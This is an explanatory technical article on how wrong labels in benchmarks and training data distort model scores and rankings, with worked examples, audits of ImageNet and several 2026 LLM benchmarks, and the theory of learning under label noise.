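One wrong reference value can lower the scores of models that answer correctly and raise the scores of models that match the error. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) includes a problem on the highest speed at which a dragon-dance procession can move without any handle exceeding 2 metres per second. The reference answer, taken from a published solution, was 1.406 m/s. That solution checked the speeds only at whole seconds and missed the peak at 14.48 seconds, when one handle would reach 2.26 m/s. Twelve models gave the correct value, 1.246 m/s, and scored 49.82% on the problem, while two that matched the wrong value scored 100%. Those two may have repeated the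 shortcut or known the published answer, and the scores alone can't show which.

Models can also learn the labelers' habits from training data. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 image models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels their reviewers had corrected. The models that best matched the original, wrong labels did worst against the corrected ones. None of the models had trained on these photographs, so they had not memorized the wrong labels. The larger models may instead have learned patterns of error shared by the training and test labels.

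If a model agrees unusually often with reference answers that stronger, independent models reject, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* recommends that the model's developers check its training data for overlap with the benchmark before they treat a higher score as progress.

A lax software test can only raise a score, because correct programs still pass it, whereas a wrong letter in an answer key can also lower one. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) compared the official results of 30 leading coding agents on SWE-bench Verified with those from stricter tests. For the median agent, 17.7% of passing solutions failed the stricter tests, and the range across all 30 agents was 10.8% to 23.2%.

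An agent that officially passes 78% of the tasks would drop to about 64% at the median rate. If the stricter tests are right, the bound implies that at least 14% of the tasks have tests that accept a wrong program. The 64% isn't a true score, because the correction removes undeserved passes but doesn't credit correct programs that overly strict tests rejected.

### Hard questions and plateaus

Wrong labels on hard questions lower strong models' scores the most, because weak models would have failed many of those questions anyway. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 questions in the running example are hard. The 97% model gets 99% of the easy questions and 89% of the hard ones right. A weaker model gets 90% and 40% right, for a true score of 80%. The table compares 500 wrong labels spread over the whole test with 500 only on hard questions.

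| Model | True score | Wrong labels spread evenly | Wrong labels all on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 97% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| Weaker | 80% | 76.3% | 79.0% |
| Gap | 17 points | 15.9 points | 13.7 points |

When the errors fall on hard questions, the stronger model loses 4.3 points and the weaker one loses only 1. A quarter of the hard questions are mislabeled, so a perfect model would score 75% on them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once models have mastered the easy majority of a test, only the hard questions separate them. The relevant noise rate is then the one among the hard questions, which is 25% in this example, and the test's overall rate of 5% is misleading.

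Stronger models don't always lose more points to wrong labels in practice. In Zhai and colleagues' recheck of Humanity's Last Exam, the repairs raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score more than that of the higher-scoring Gemini 3 Pro, because Gemini had already matched more of the original answers and had less to regain. Some of those original answers may have been correct, since some repairs changed only the question.

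As models improve, wrong labels also account for a larger share of their apparent failures. The weaker model in the table, with errors spread evenly, is marked wrong on 2,367 questions, but 400 of those answers (17%) are right. The 97% model is marked wrong on 780 questions, and 485 of those answers (62%) are right.

Ansari and colleagues found an even more lopsided split on real benchmarks. They attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors across six physics benchmarks to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading program and 19 to the model. On four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The split therefore applies to a strong model's failures, and the share of faulty questions in the full benchmarks is lower.

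Recorded scores therefore level off below 100%. The next table shows this on the four-option test with 5% of labels wrong, as a model's true error rate repeatedly halves.

| True error rate | Recorded score | Gain from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 87.5% | |
| 4% | 91.3% | 3.7 points |
| 2% | 93.1% | 1.9 points |
| 1% | 94.1% | 0.9 points |

The model now makes an eighth as many mistakes as before, but its recorded error rate only roughly halves, from 12.5% to 5.9%. On a chart of scores over time, the technology would appear to be approaching its limits.

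CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is a good real example because Ansari and colleagues kept almost all of its questions. They repaired 29, removed one, and graded answers the same way before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs supplied a missing assumption, which may have made those problems slightly easier, but the original score was still a poor measure of the model's ability.

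Grading can also lower a score. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues graded its answers to 56 of those problems against solutions their own physicists had derived, and the model scored 82.6% before they repaired any questions. They attribute most of the difference to the evaluation procedure, though they could not check the official answers for errors because they had no access to them.

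The plateau on SWE-bench Verified probably has several causes. Dong and colleagues report that the ten best agents each solve between 76% and 80% of the tasks, but together solve 91%. Tasks that none of them can pass therefore account for at most 9 of the 20 to 24 points each agent loses. Faulty tests may account for more than 9 points, because agents sometimes pass them by guessing or from memory.

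## When do wrong test labels change which model ranks first?

Wrong test labels put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one when they shift the scores in its favor by more than the stronger model's true lead. Random errors rarely do this. Systematic errors can, but in most audits so far, the same model stayed first after correcting the labels or removing faulty questions. In the exceptions, the leading models had close scores or the grader was faulty.

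### Random errors

As the previous section showed, random label errors multiply the gap between two models by 1 − ε(1 + q), where ε is the noise rate and q is the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong label. The order can reverse only if this factor is negative. With evenly spread errors, that requires a noise rate above 75% on a four-option test or 50% on a two-option test, which is too high for any usable answer key.

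This argument assumes that the label errors are independent of both models' answers, and it describes the average over many tests. On one small test, a few random errors can fall on questions that only one of the models got right, so a very small lead can still disappear.

### How far a gap can shift

Without independence, the gap depends on what each model does on the mislabeled questions. As before, let u be the share of them that a model answers correctly and m the share on which it gives the same wrong answer as the label. Its recorded score is then its true score plus ε(m − u). For two models A and B, subtracting one score from the other gives

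recorded gap = true gap + ε[(m_A − u_A) − (m_B − u_B)].

If m − u is the same for both models, the wrong labels shift both scores equally. The ranking can therefore reverse only if the models behave differently on the mislabeled questions. The table shows how one mislabeled question changes A's lead, in marks.

| Answers to a mislabeled question | A's true lead | A's recorded lead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
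| A is right, B matches the wrong label | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| A is right, B is wrong in another way | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| A is wrong in another way, B matches the wrong label | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both give the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No question can change the lead by more than 2 marks, so

|recorded gap − true gap| ≤ 2ε.

No pattern of label errors can therefore erase a true lead of more than 2ε. The last row gives a second limit. If two models' answers differ on only 4% of the questions, label errors can't shift their gap by more than 8 points, whatever the noise rate. Anyone with both sets of answers can count these questions without knowing which answers are right.

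Suppose two models have true scores of 97% and 94% on 10,000 questions, 500 of which are mislabeled. In the worst case, the stronger model answers all 500 correctly and the weaker one gives the wrong label for all 500. Their recorded scores are then 92% and 99%, so the stronger model goes from 3 points ahead to 7 points behind.

A reversal takes much less than that. If the stronger model answers all 500 mislabeled items correctly, the weaker one overtakes it by matching 151 of the wrong labels and answering the other 349 items correctly. If the true lead were half a point, 26 matches would be enough.

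The order can also reverse when neither model's answers match any wrong labels, as is usual when answers are large numbers or formulas. This happens if the stronger model scores slightly lower on the correctly labeled questions and is more accurate overall only because of the mislabeled ones, where its correct answers are marked wrong.

### The ImageNet rankings

The best-known evidence comes from Northcutt and colleagues (2021), who searched for label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. For each dataset, they used a trained model to flag examples whose recorded label looked unlikely. Five online workers then judged whether the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither fit each flagged example. If fewer than three supported the recorded label, the researchers counted it as an error. For two very large datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers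 checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

| Dataset | Content | Labels found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
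| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 10.12% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. These figures are minimums because the workers saw only flagged examples. A separate expert check that included unflagged images put ImageNet's rate closer to 20%.

Correcting the ImageNet labels left the order of 34 existing image models essentially unchanged. But the order changed considerably on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a better label.

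| Model | Matches the original, wrong label | Rank | Gives the corrected label | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. AlexNet and two other weak models rank near the bottom by both measures, so the reversal isn't complete.

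The formula for the gap explains why such a large change hardly affects the full ranking. The 1,428 images are only 2.9% of those the researchers scored. Correcting their labels raises NASNet-large's overall score by about 1.4 points and ResNet-18's by about 2.2, so the gap narrows by 0.9 points. A difference of this size could swap two models only if their scores were less than 0.9 points apart.

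The way the researchers chose the images may have exaggerated the reversal. Each corrected label was the top prediction of the network that flagged the image, which the paper lists as a ResNet-50, so similar models might match the corrections more often. ResNet-18 and one version of ResNet-50 come first and second, but another version of ResNet-50 came 28th, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. Larger models may learn the labelers' habits from the training data, and developers may also have favored those models' designs because they scored well against the original test labels.

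### What the "6% more" result varies

The paper's abstract also reports that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabeled images in the test rises by "just 6%". The experiment varies which images are in the test and scores both models against the corrected labels throughout. It adds no wrong labels to the answer key, so it doesn't show that adding a few more would reverse the ranking.

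Northcutt and colleagues dropped the images whose label errors had no agreed correction, which left 48,512. Of these, 2.9% had originally had a wrong label. The researchers calculated how the scores would change if they removed correctly labeled images at random, raising the share of originally mislabeled ones. ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when that share reaches 9%, an increase of about 6 percentage points. Reaching 9% requires removing about 33,000 of the 47,000 correctly labeled images.

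ResNet-18 wins at that point because it is better on the kind of image that labelers got wrong, and such images now make up three times as large a share of the test. When models are scored against the original labels, the larger ones tend to stay ahead however large that share is. A company whose own data contained many such images might therefore choose ResNet-50 for its score on the original labels when ResNet-18 would work better.

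For the two networks to switch ranks at 9%, ResNet-50's lead on the correctly labeled images must also have been small, only about 0.9 to 1.5 points, depending on which version the researchers used.

The paper gives a similar result for CIFAR-10, where the smaller VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19 after an increase of 5 points. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 18 corrected images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

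### Recent audits of language models

Four studies from 2026 show how better questions or better grading affect the ranking of newer models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) removed badly written multiple-choice questions. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) removed tasks that an AI agent flagged as faulty. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) removed medical questions with doubtful answer keys. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions and replaced the grading program.

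| Test | Study | First place | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 multiple-choice benchmarks | Balepur and colleagues | Passed from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 places |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wang and colleagues | Unchanged | 8 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Wang and colleagues | Unchanged | 7 places |
| Four medical benchmarks | Nananukul and Kejriwal | Unchanged | One tie broken |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Ballon and colleagues | Passed to Gemini 3 Pro | At least 1 place |

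Balepur and colleagues used language models to check questions for writing flaws against 19 rules that educators follow, such as wording the question clearly and having exactly one right answer. They scored ten models with and without the questions that broke at least two rules. With all the questions included, GPT-5 led with 87.8%, and the top four models were within 2 points of each other. Without the flawed questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first with 96.1%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 95.8%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth.

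Removing any large group of questions can disturb a close ranking, so the researchers also removed the same number at random, 100 times. GPT-5 stayed first on average, so its fall probably comes from the flawed questions. Gemini, however, rose to second even with random removal, probably because removal changed the mix of benchmarks. For example, every HellaSwag question in the sample broke at least two rules, so that benchmark dropped out entirely. The flaws may therefore explain only one of the two places that Gemini gained. Most of the common flaws concern clarity, so this is indirect evidence about wrong labels.

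**Faulty agent tasks.** Wang and colleagues audited 168 benchmarks and recalculated scores on five that test agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Removing every flagged task raised scores by 10.5 points on average. The flags cover unclear instructions and broken software environments as well as faulty tests and wrong answers. Human reviewers checked 25 of the serious problems flagged in SWE-bench Verified and fully agreed with 92% of them.

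The researchers published new rankings for two of the five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three agents kept their places, but one agent rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th. These changes in rank correspond to small differences in score. The agents from 5th to 15th place were originally within 2 points of each other, and in the new ranking the agents from 4th to 15th were within 0.8 points, which is at most four tasks. When the researchers removed only the tasks with serious problems, most agents moved by no more than two places.

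The agents' gains on Terminal-Bench 2 differ more. Three entries built with the ForgeCode system gained only 6 to 8 points after the flagged tasks were removed, while ten of the other twelve in the top 15 gained more than 10. As a result, one agent went from 4.5 points behind ForgeCode's best entry to 1.3 points ahead. The ForgeCode entries must have been passing more of the flagged tasks. They may have been better at guessing what unclear instructions meant, or their developers may have tuned them to the benchmark. But the original order was already uncertain, because Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks and a score of 80% therefore has a margin of sampling error of about 8 points.

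Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys for the 107 questions that every model missed, the 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and 60 that every model got right. Claude flagged 136 questions, and 125 of those flags remained after a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, checked them. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. Qwen 3.7 Plus stayed first, although it had led by only about half a point.

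The only change in the ranking was that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two had been tied, with 2,671 correct answers each by the published scores. Pro had agreed with the key on about 28 of the flagged questions and Flash on about 19, so removing those questions lowered Pro's count more. No clinician checked the flags, so some of the flagged keys may have been correct, and Flash may have answered more of those questions wrong.

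Correcting the labels on the 107 questions that every model missed could change the ranking, although removing those questions would not. Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that the questions cannot change the ranking because they lower every score equally. But on 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the recorded one. If that answer is right, correcting the label would give a mark only to the models that chose it.

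A faulty grading program that treats models differently can change their order even if the labels stay the same. Ballon and colleagues tested five models on 4,181 math competition problems. They graded the answers with Omni-Judge, a model trained for this benchmark, and again with GPT-5 mini. Switching to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place.

Omni-Judge gave three of the five models clearly lower scores than GPT-5 mini did, by about 7, 10 and 12 points on the hardest quarter of the problems. It scored the other two, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, 2 to 4 points higher on those problems. The choice of grader could therefore change the gap between two models by up to 16 points, far more than the label corrections did on ImageNet.

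Two mathematicians checked 100 of GPT-5's answers on which the graders disagreed. They set aside 14 with faulty questions or reference answers, and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Most of its errors were failures to recognise that two expressions were equal, such as a fraction and its simplified form. This is good evidence that GPT-5 mini is the better grader, but less direct evidence that the new order is right, because this sample included only GPT-5's answers. The researchers also did not correct the reference answers, so both rankings still rely on some wrong labels.

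### Close models near the ceiling

Large error rates often leave a ranking mostly unchanged. FrontierMath's ranking stayed similar after Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of its problems, and the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam changed only by one broken tie. The models in those comparisons were often many points apart, and they tended to lose marks on the same faulty questions. Almost any order would have been possible under the 2ε bound, so the bound is a poor guide to how much rankings usually change.

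The ranking of strong models on an old benchmark is more fragile. Their true scores may differ by a point or less, while the number of wrong labels is the same as when the benchmark was new. The questions that still separate them are also more likely to be faulty. In the medical audit, Claude Opus 5.5 and the second reviewer rejected the answer keys for 13% of the questions on which the four best models disagreed, but for none of the 60 that every model got right. The 125 flagged questions were only 4% of the whole test. The relevant noise rate for comparing two close models is the rate among the questions they answer differently.

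Wrong labels can also hide a difference between two models without reversing their order. In Ansari and colleagues' physics audit, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 both scored 47.0% on the full set. After the physicists removed the faulty questions, Fable led by 2.9 points.

### Label errors and sampling error on a 500-question test

Many benchmarks have about 500 questions, so few that sampling error alone may change the order. Suppose two models have true scores of 90% and 88% on 500 questions. Both are right on 420 questions, only the better model is right on 30, only the weaker one is right on 20, and neither is right on the other 30. The better model leads by 10 questions.

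Both models answer the same questions, so the uncertainty in the gap comes mainly from the 50 that only one of them gets right. If D is the share of such questions, g the gap and n the number of questions, the 95% margin of sampling error is approximately

1.96 √((D − g²) / n).

That margin is 2.8 points here, so the test can't show which model is better even with a perfect answer key. The table compares the margin with the effect of wrong labels, assuming four options per question.

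| Wrong labels | Average shift if errors are random | Largest possible shift | Margin of sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | 0.03 points | 2 points | ± 2.8 points |
| 10 (2%) | 0.05 points | 4 points | ± 2.8 points |
| 25 (5%) | 0.13 points | 10 points | ± 2.8 points |

If the label errors are random, sampling error matters far more than they do. Even 25 random label errors would typically move the gap between the models on a particular test by only about half a point in either direction. But if the errors follow a pattern that favors one model, as few as seven could shift the gap as much as sampling error does.

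The agent results fall between these extremes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and the gap between the two agents that moved eight places went from a 2-point lead for one to a half-point lead for the other. That 2.5-point shift is about the size of the sampling margin in the example.

As with a single score, a longer test reduces only the sampling error. With 5,000 questions of the same kind, the margin of sampling error falls to 0.9 points. But if 1% of the labels are wrong, they can still shift the lead by up to 2 points, which is enough to erase it.

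## Why do some wrong training labels average out while others are learned?

A wrong training label tends to average out if the model also sees many similar examples that are correctly labeled. The model learns the error if most of the similar examples share it, or if training goes on long enough for the model to memorize individual labels. A few hundred errors of one kind can therefore harm the model more than thousands of random ones.

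### The model learns the recorded frequencies

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of wolves, 50 of them with random wrong labels, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes those 50 from the rest. Training usually minimizes a measure of error called cross-entropy, which penalizes the model for giving the recorded label a low probability. If the model gives "wolf" a probability c, each photograph labeled "wolf" pushes c up with a force proportional to 1 − c, and each mislabeled one pushes it down with a force proportional to c.

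At the start, with ten classes and c at 10%, the 950 right labels push up with a total force of 855, and the 50 wrong ones push down with a force of 5. The model quickly learns to answer "wolf". The two forces balance when

950(1 − c) = 50c,

which gives c = 95%, the share of these photographs that have the label "wolf".

The same holds for any pattern of errors. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training converges to the frequencies of the recorded labels, whatever the true ones are. Let p_k be the true probability that an example belongs to class k, and p′_k the probability that its recorded label is k. With K classes and a noise rate η spread evenly over the wrong labels,

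p′_k = (1 − η)p_k + (1 − p_k)η/(K − 1) = η/(K − 1) + p_k[1 − ηK/(K − 1)].

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the bracket is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, so the most likely class stays the most likely. This limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten, and 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000 (*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, 2022). With ten classes and 80% of the labels wrong, 20% of wolf photographs are still labeled "wolf", and only about 9% have each of the other labels.

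Random label errors can average out until the labels carry no information. With ten classes, this happens at a noise rate of 90%, because replacing every label with a random draw from all ten classes would still leave one in ten correct by chance. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) defines random noise using such draws.

This result depends on the model being flexible enough to match the recorded frequencies everywhere. A simpler model has to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others, and wrong labels can shift that trade-off. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) proves that even random noise can mislead a linear model trained with many standard measures of error, but not a model without that restriction. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves that some measures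 of error, including mean absolute error, tolerate random noise up to the same (K − 1)/K limit for any type of model.

### Confidence falls before accuracy

Random noise lowers a model's confidence even when its answers stay the same. In the wolf example, the model correctly answers "wolf" every time, but its confidence is only 95%, so its calibration is off by 5 points.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used 2,818 examples to fine-tune a model that chooses between named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Making 10% of the training labels wrong at random had no detectable effect on accuracy. But the model trained on clean labels was overconfident, whereas in every run with added errors the model's average confidence was below its accuracy. Part of this drop in confidence may come from a final step that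 adjusts the model's confidence, because that step also used some of the wrong labels.

Underconfidence matters if a company uses the model's probabilities, for example to send every case below 97% to a human. It may do no harm if the company uses only the model's answers.

### Unequal error rates move the decision threshold

The best guess can change when one class has more label errors than another. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out the two-class case. Let ρ₊ be the share of positives recorded as negatives, and ρ₋ the share of negatives recorded as positives. An example with a true probability p of being positive has the recorded label "positive" with probability

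p′ = (1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p.

A model trained on the recorded labels answers "positive" when p′ is above 1/2. Solving for p gives

p > (1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

If positives and negatives are mislabeled at the same rate, the threshold for predicting "positive" stays at a true probability of 1/2. If 10% of positives are recorded as negatives and every negative has the right label, the threshold rises to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The model then predicts "negative" for examples whose true probability of being positive is between 0.50 and 0.56, although "positive" is the better guess. It still classifies clear positives correctly, because 90% of them have the right label.

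Accuracy drops only slightly if few examples are this uncertain. At the top of the range, the model is wrong 56% of the time instead of 44%, so each example in the range adds at most 11 points of error. If 3% of all examples are spread evenly across the range, accuracy drops by about 0.17 points.

| Positives recorded as negatives | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
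| 32% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

The 32% row matches the earlier example, in which 160 of a company's 500 wolves are labeled "husky". Among blurry photographs that each have a 70% chance of showing a wolf and otherwise show a husky, about 48% are labeled "wolf", so the model answers "husky". If just over half of the wolves (251) were labeled "husky", the model would call even the clearest wolf a husky. Those errors would affect only 2.5% of the company's 10,000 photographs, whereas random errors would have to affect 90% of the labels to hide the right answer.

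Ghosh and colleagues show that when label noise depends on the class and the classes are perfectly separable, their noise-tolerant measures of error still lead to the right classifier if the correct label is the most common one within every class. The overall noise rate isn't part of this condition.

A shifted threshold is easy to fix if the error rates are known. Because p′ rises with p, the noise doesn't change the order of examples from least to most likely positive. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) notes that the only difficulty left is choosing the cutoff. Natarajan and colleagues show that the right cutoff for the model's probability is (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is 0.45 in the example with 10% errors. Developers who don't know the error rates can try several cutoffs, but they need some trustworthy labels to see which works best.

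### How much extra data random noise costs

Random errors average out only if the model has enough examples. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) calculated how many it needs when there are two classes. Their learner picks whichever of N possible classification rules disagrees with the fewest recorded labels.

A rule with a true error rate R disagrees on average with a share η + R(1 − 2η) of the recorded labels, the same formula as for recorded error rates on a two-class test. The noise doesn't change the order of the rules, but it shrinks the correct rule's lead over a rule with error rate e from e to e(1 − 2η). Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller lead takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples.

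Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states the full result. The chosen rule has an error rate below e, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / [e²(1 − 2η)²].

| Noise rate | Extra data needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 178% |
| 40% | 2,400% |

For 1,000 rules, with e and δ both 5%, the formula gives about 8,500 examples as the noise rate approaches zero and 10,500 at a noise rate of 5%. Both totals are far higher than necessary. With perfect labels, Angluin and Laird's simpler result requires only about 200 examples, because the learner can reject a rule at its first mistake. Laird later proved a better bound for noisy labels that grows with 1/e instead of 1/e².

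The noise factor is more reliable than the totals. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of examples must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)² even for a learner that uses quantum data, so no better algorithm can avoid this growth. These results give the growth rate without constant factors, so 23% is only a rough guide.

The bound also assumes that:

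- there are two classes, and every label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the example and of the other labels;
- one of the N rules is exactly right;
- the learner knows some upper limit on the noise rate below 50%, though it can also estimate one from the data;
- the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements, which may take an impractical amount of computing.

Diochnos explains that a measure of the rules' complexity can replace N when there are infinitely many rules. Even then, the bound doesn't describe fine-tuning well, because a large network can often fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones.

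Random label noise does less harm when there are more classes. Noise of 20% shrinks the lead of the right class to 60% of its size with two classes, but only to 78% with twelve, because the wrong labels are spread over eleven alternatives. If the errors instead swap similar classes in pairs, the lead over the similar class shrinks to 60% regardless of the number of classes. By the same square rule, training with paired errors would require about 2.8 times as much data, compared with about 1.6 times for random errors across twelve classes.

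Khan and Misri's results fit this reasoning. At a 20% noise rate, replacing labels with the option the model most often confused with the right one lowered accuracy more than twice as much as random replacement did. They ran each version only once. The gap may also be partly because they chose options that the model already found hard to tell apart.

### When more data does not help

If most of the recorded labels for some kind of example are wrong, collecting more such labels only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Kearns and Li showed how much harm an adversary can do if it controls a share η of the training examples and can change both the examples and their labels. Diochnos gives a short proof of their result.

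Suppose that a share e of all photographs show one unusual animal, which is either a wolf or a husky. The adversary uses every opportunity to insert a photograph of this animal with the wrong label. The training set then contains a share (1 − η)e of correctly labeled photographs of the animal and a share η of wrongly labeled ones. If these are equal, nothing in the data indicates which label is right, and a learner that gets the animal wrong has an error rate of

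e = η / (1 − η).

At a noise rate of 5%, that is 5.3%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) likewise reports that learners can reach any accuracy below 100% under random noise, but that under several kinds of adversarial noise they cannot get their error rate much below the noise rate.

The adversary's bad intentions don't explain why this noise is so harmful. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can change only labels, and only on a random 5% of examples. A learner that minimizes disagreements needs no more data against this adversary than against random noise. The adversary can't choose which examples fall in the 5%, so the right label stays in the majority for every kind of example.

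Human labelers' unintentional errors concentrate on certain kinds of example, such as blurry photographs. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of the true class's lead over its closest rival remains for each example. If the true class has a probability of 100%, but only 60% of the recorded labels are correct and the rest are split 30% and 10% between two other classes, its lead falls from 100 percentage points to 30. If a wrong label is the most common one, none of the lead remains.

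Suppose that on 2% of examples in a ten-class task, the correct label is no longer the one most likely to be assigned. Zhu and colleagues' results imply that, in the worst case, any method trained only on the noisy labels adds at least 1.8 percentage points of error, however much data it has. With enough data, a method that ignores the noise adds at most 2 points. So without further information, such as rechecked labels or reliable knowledge of the error pattern, no method can guarantee a result much better than ordinary training.

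### Memorization

The balance at 95% confidence holds only while the model can't distinguish the 50 mislabeled wolves from the others. A large network can eventually distinguish them by incidental details, such as a fence in the background, and learn the wrong label for each mislabeled picture separately.

Two simple programs show why wrong labels can do harm in some cases and average out in others. One gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. The other uses the majority label of the five most similar ones. In a two-class task where similar photographs always belong to the same class and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the first program is wrong 5% of the time because it copies individual labels. The second is wrong only 0.12% of the time because it averages over five. If the errors follow a pattern and all five photographs have the same wrong label,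 the second program does no better than the first.

Neural networks usually average out random wrong labels early in training and memorize them later. At first, the many correct labels push the model's weights in the same direction, while the random wrong labels push in different directions and mostly cancel out. Once the model has learned the common pattern, the correct labels have little effect on the weights. Most of the remaining error then comes from the mislabeled examples, so further training mainly fits the model to them.

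Experiments from 2017 and 2018 showed that networks can memorize wrong labels and still do well on new examples. In 2020, Liu and colleagues described how memorization happens later in training and recommended stopping before it begins. In 2022, Tänzer and colleagues found three phases when they fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to recognize names in text with noisy labels. The model first fitted the common patterns, then changed little for a while, and finally memorized the errors.

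In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with random wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the sums with wrong answers, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end, it had memorized nearly all of them and still got nearly all new sums right.

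The model also kept computing the correct answer internally. When the researchers read out its intermediate results on the memorized sums, the second of its four layers favored the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. In the third layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model had added memorization to its general method without replacing that method, which explains why memorization did so little harm. However, these results come from a task with an exact rule, random errors, and 38,000 correct examples. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results, but Du and colleagues expect the model to fail on new examples at much higher rates.

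Several training choices make harmful memorization more likely. With each extra pass over the data, the model can fit more of the remaining errors. In a small dataset, each wrong label has fewer similar examples to counteract it, and the same number of training steps means more passes. Khan and Misri trained on just 143 examples for as many steps as they had used for the full 2,818. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, but the calibration error tripled from 6.7% to 20.6%. They hadn't added any wrong labels, so this shows how repetition affects confidence, not how models memorize errors.

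A high learning rate probably also speeds up memorization in fine-tuning, because larger weight adjustments move the model further from its pretrained state in the same number of passes through the data. This evidence is indirect, and the effect may differ for networks trained from scratch.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kim and colleagues that fine-tuning a pretrained language model by training only a small number of added weights usually tolerates wrong labels better than full fine-tuning, which they attributed to a limited capacity to memorize. The 2026 paper found no such advantage in GPT-2. With 40% of labels wrong, accuracy was 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% after training a small set of added weights. It also found that wrong labels mostly changed the later layers, which hold more task-specific information.

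Researchers can partly predict which examples a model will memorize during fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that does this from the pretrained model alone. Removing the examples most at risk greatly reduced memorization, with almost no loss of usefulness. The study covers memorized text in general, so it doesn't show whether the same method would find wrong labels.

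Stopping training early helps only against errors that the model learns late. Systematic errors form common patterns, so the model learns them early, along with the correct ones. This may be why, in earlier work that *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites, BERT coped well with artificial random errors but got much worse with realistic ones.

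## How much do language models lose when a small share of fine-tuning data is wrong?

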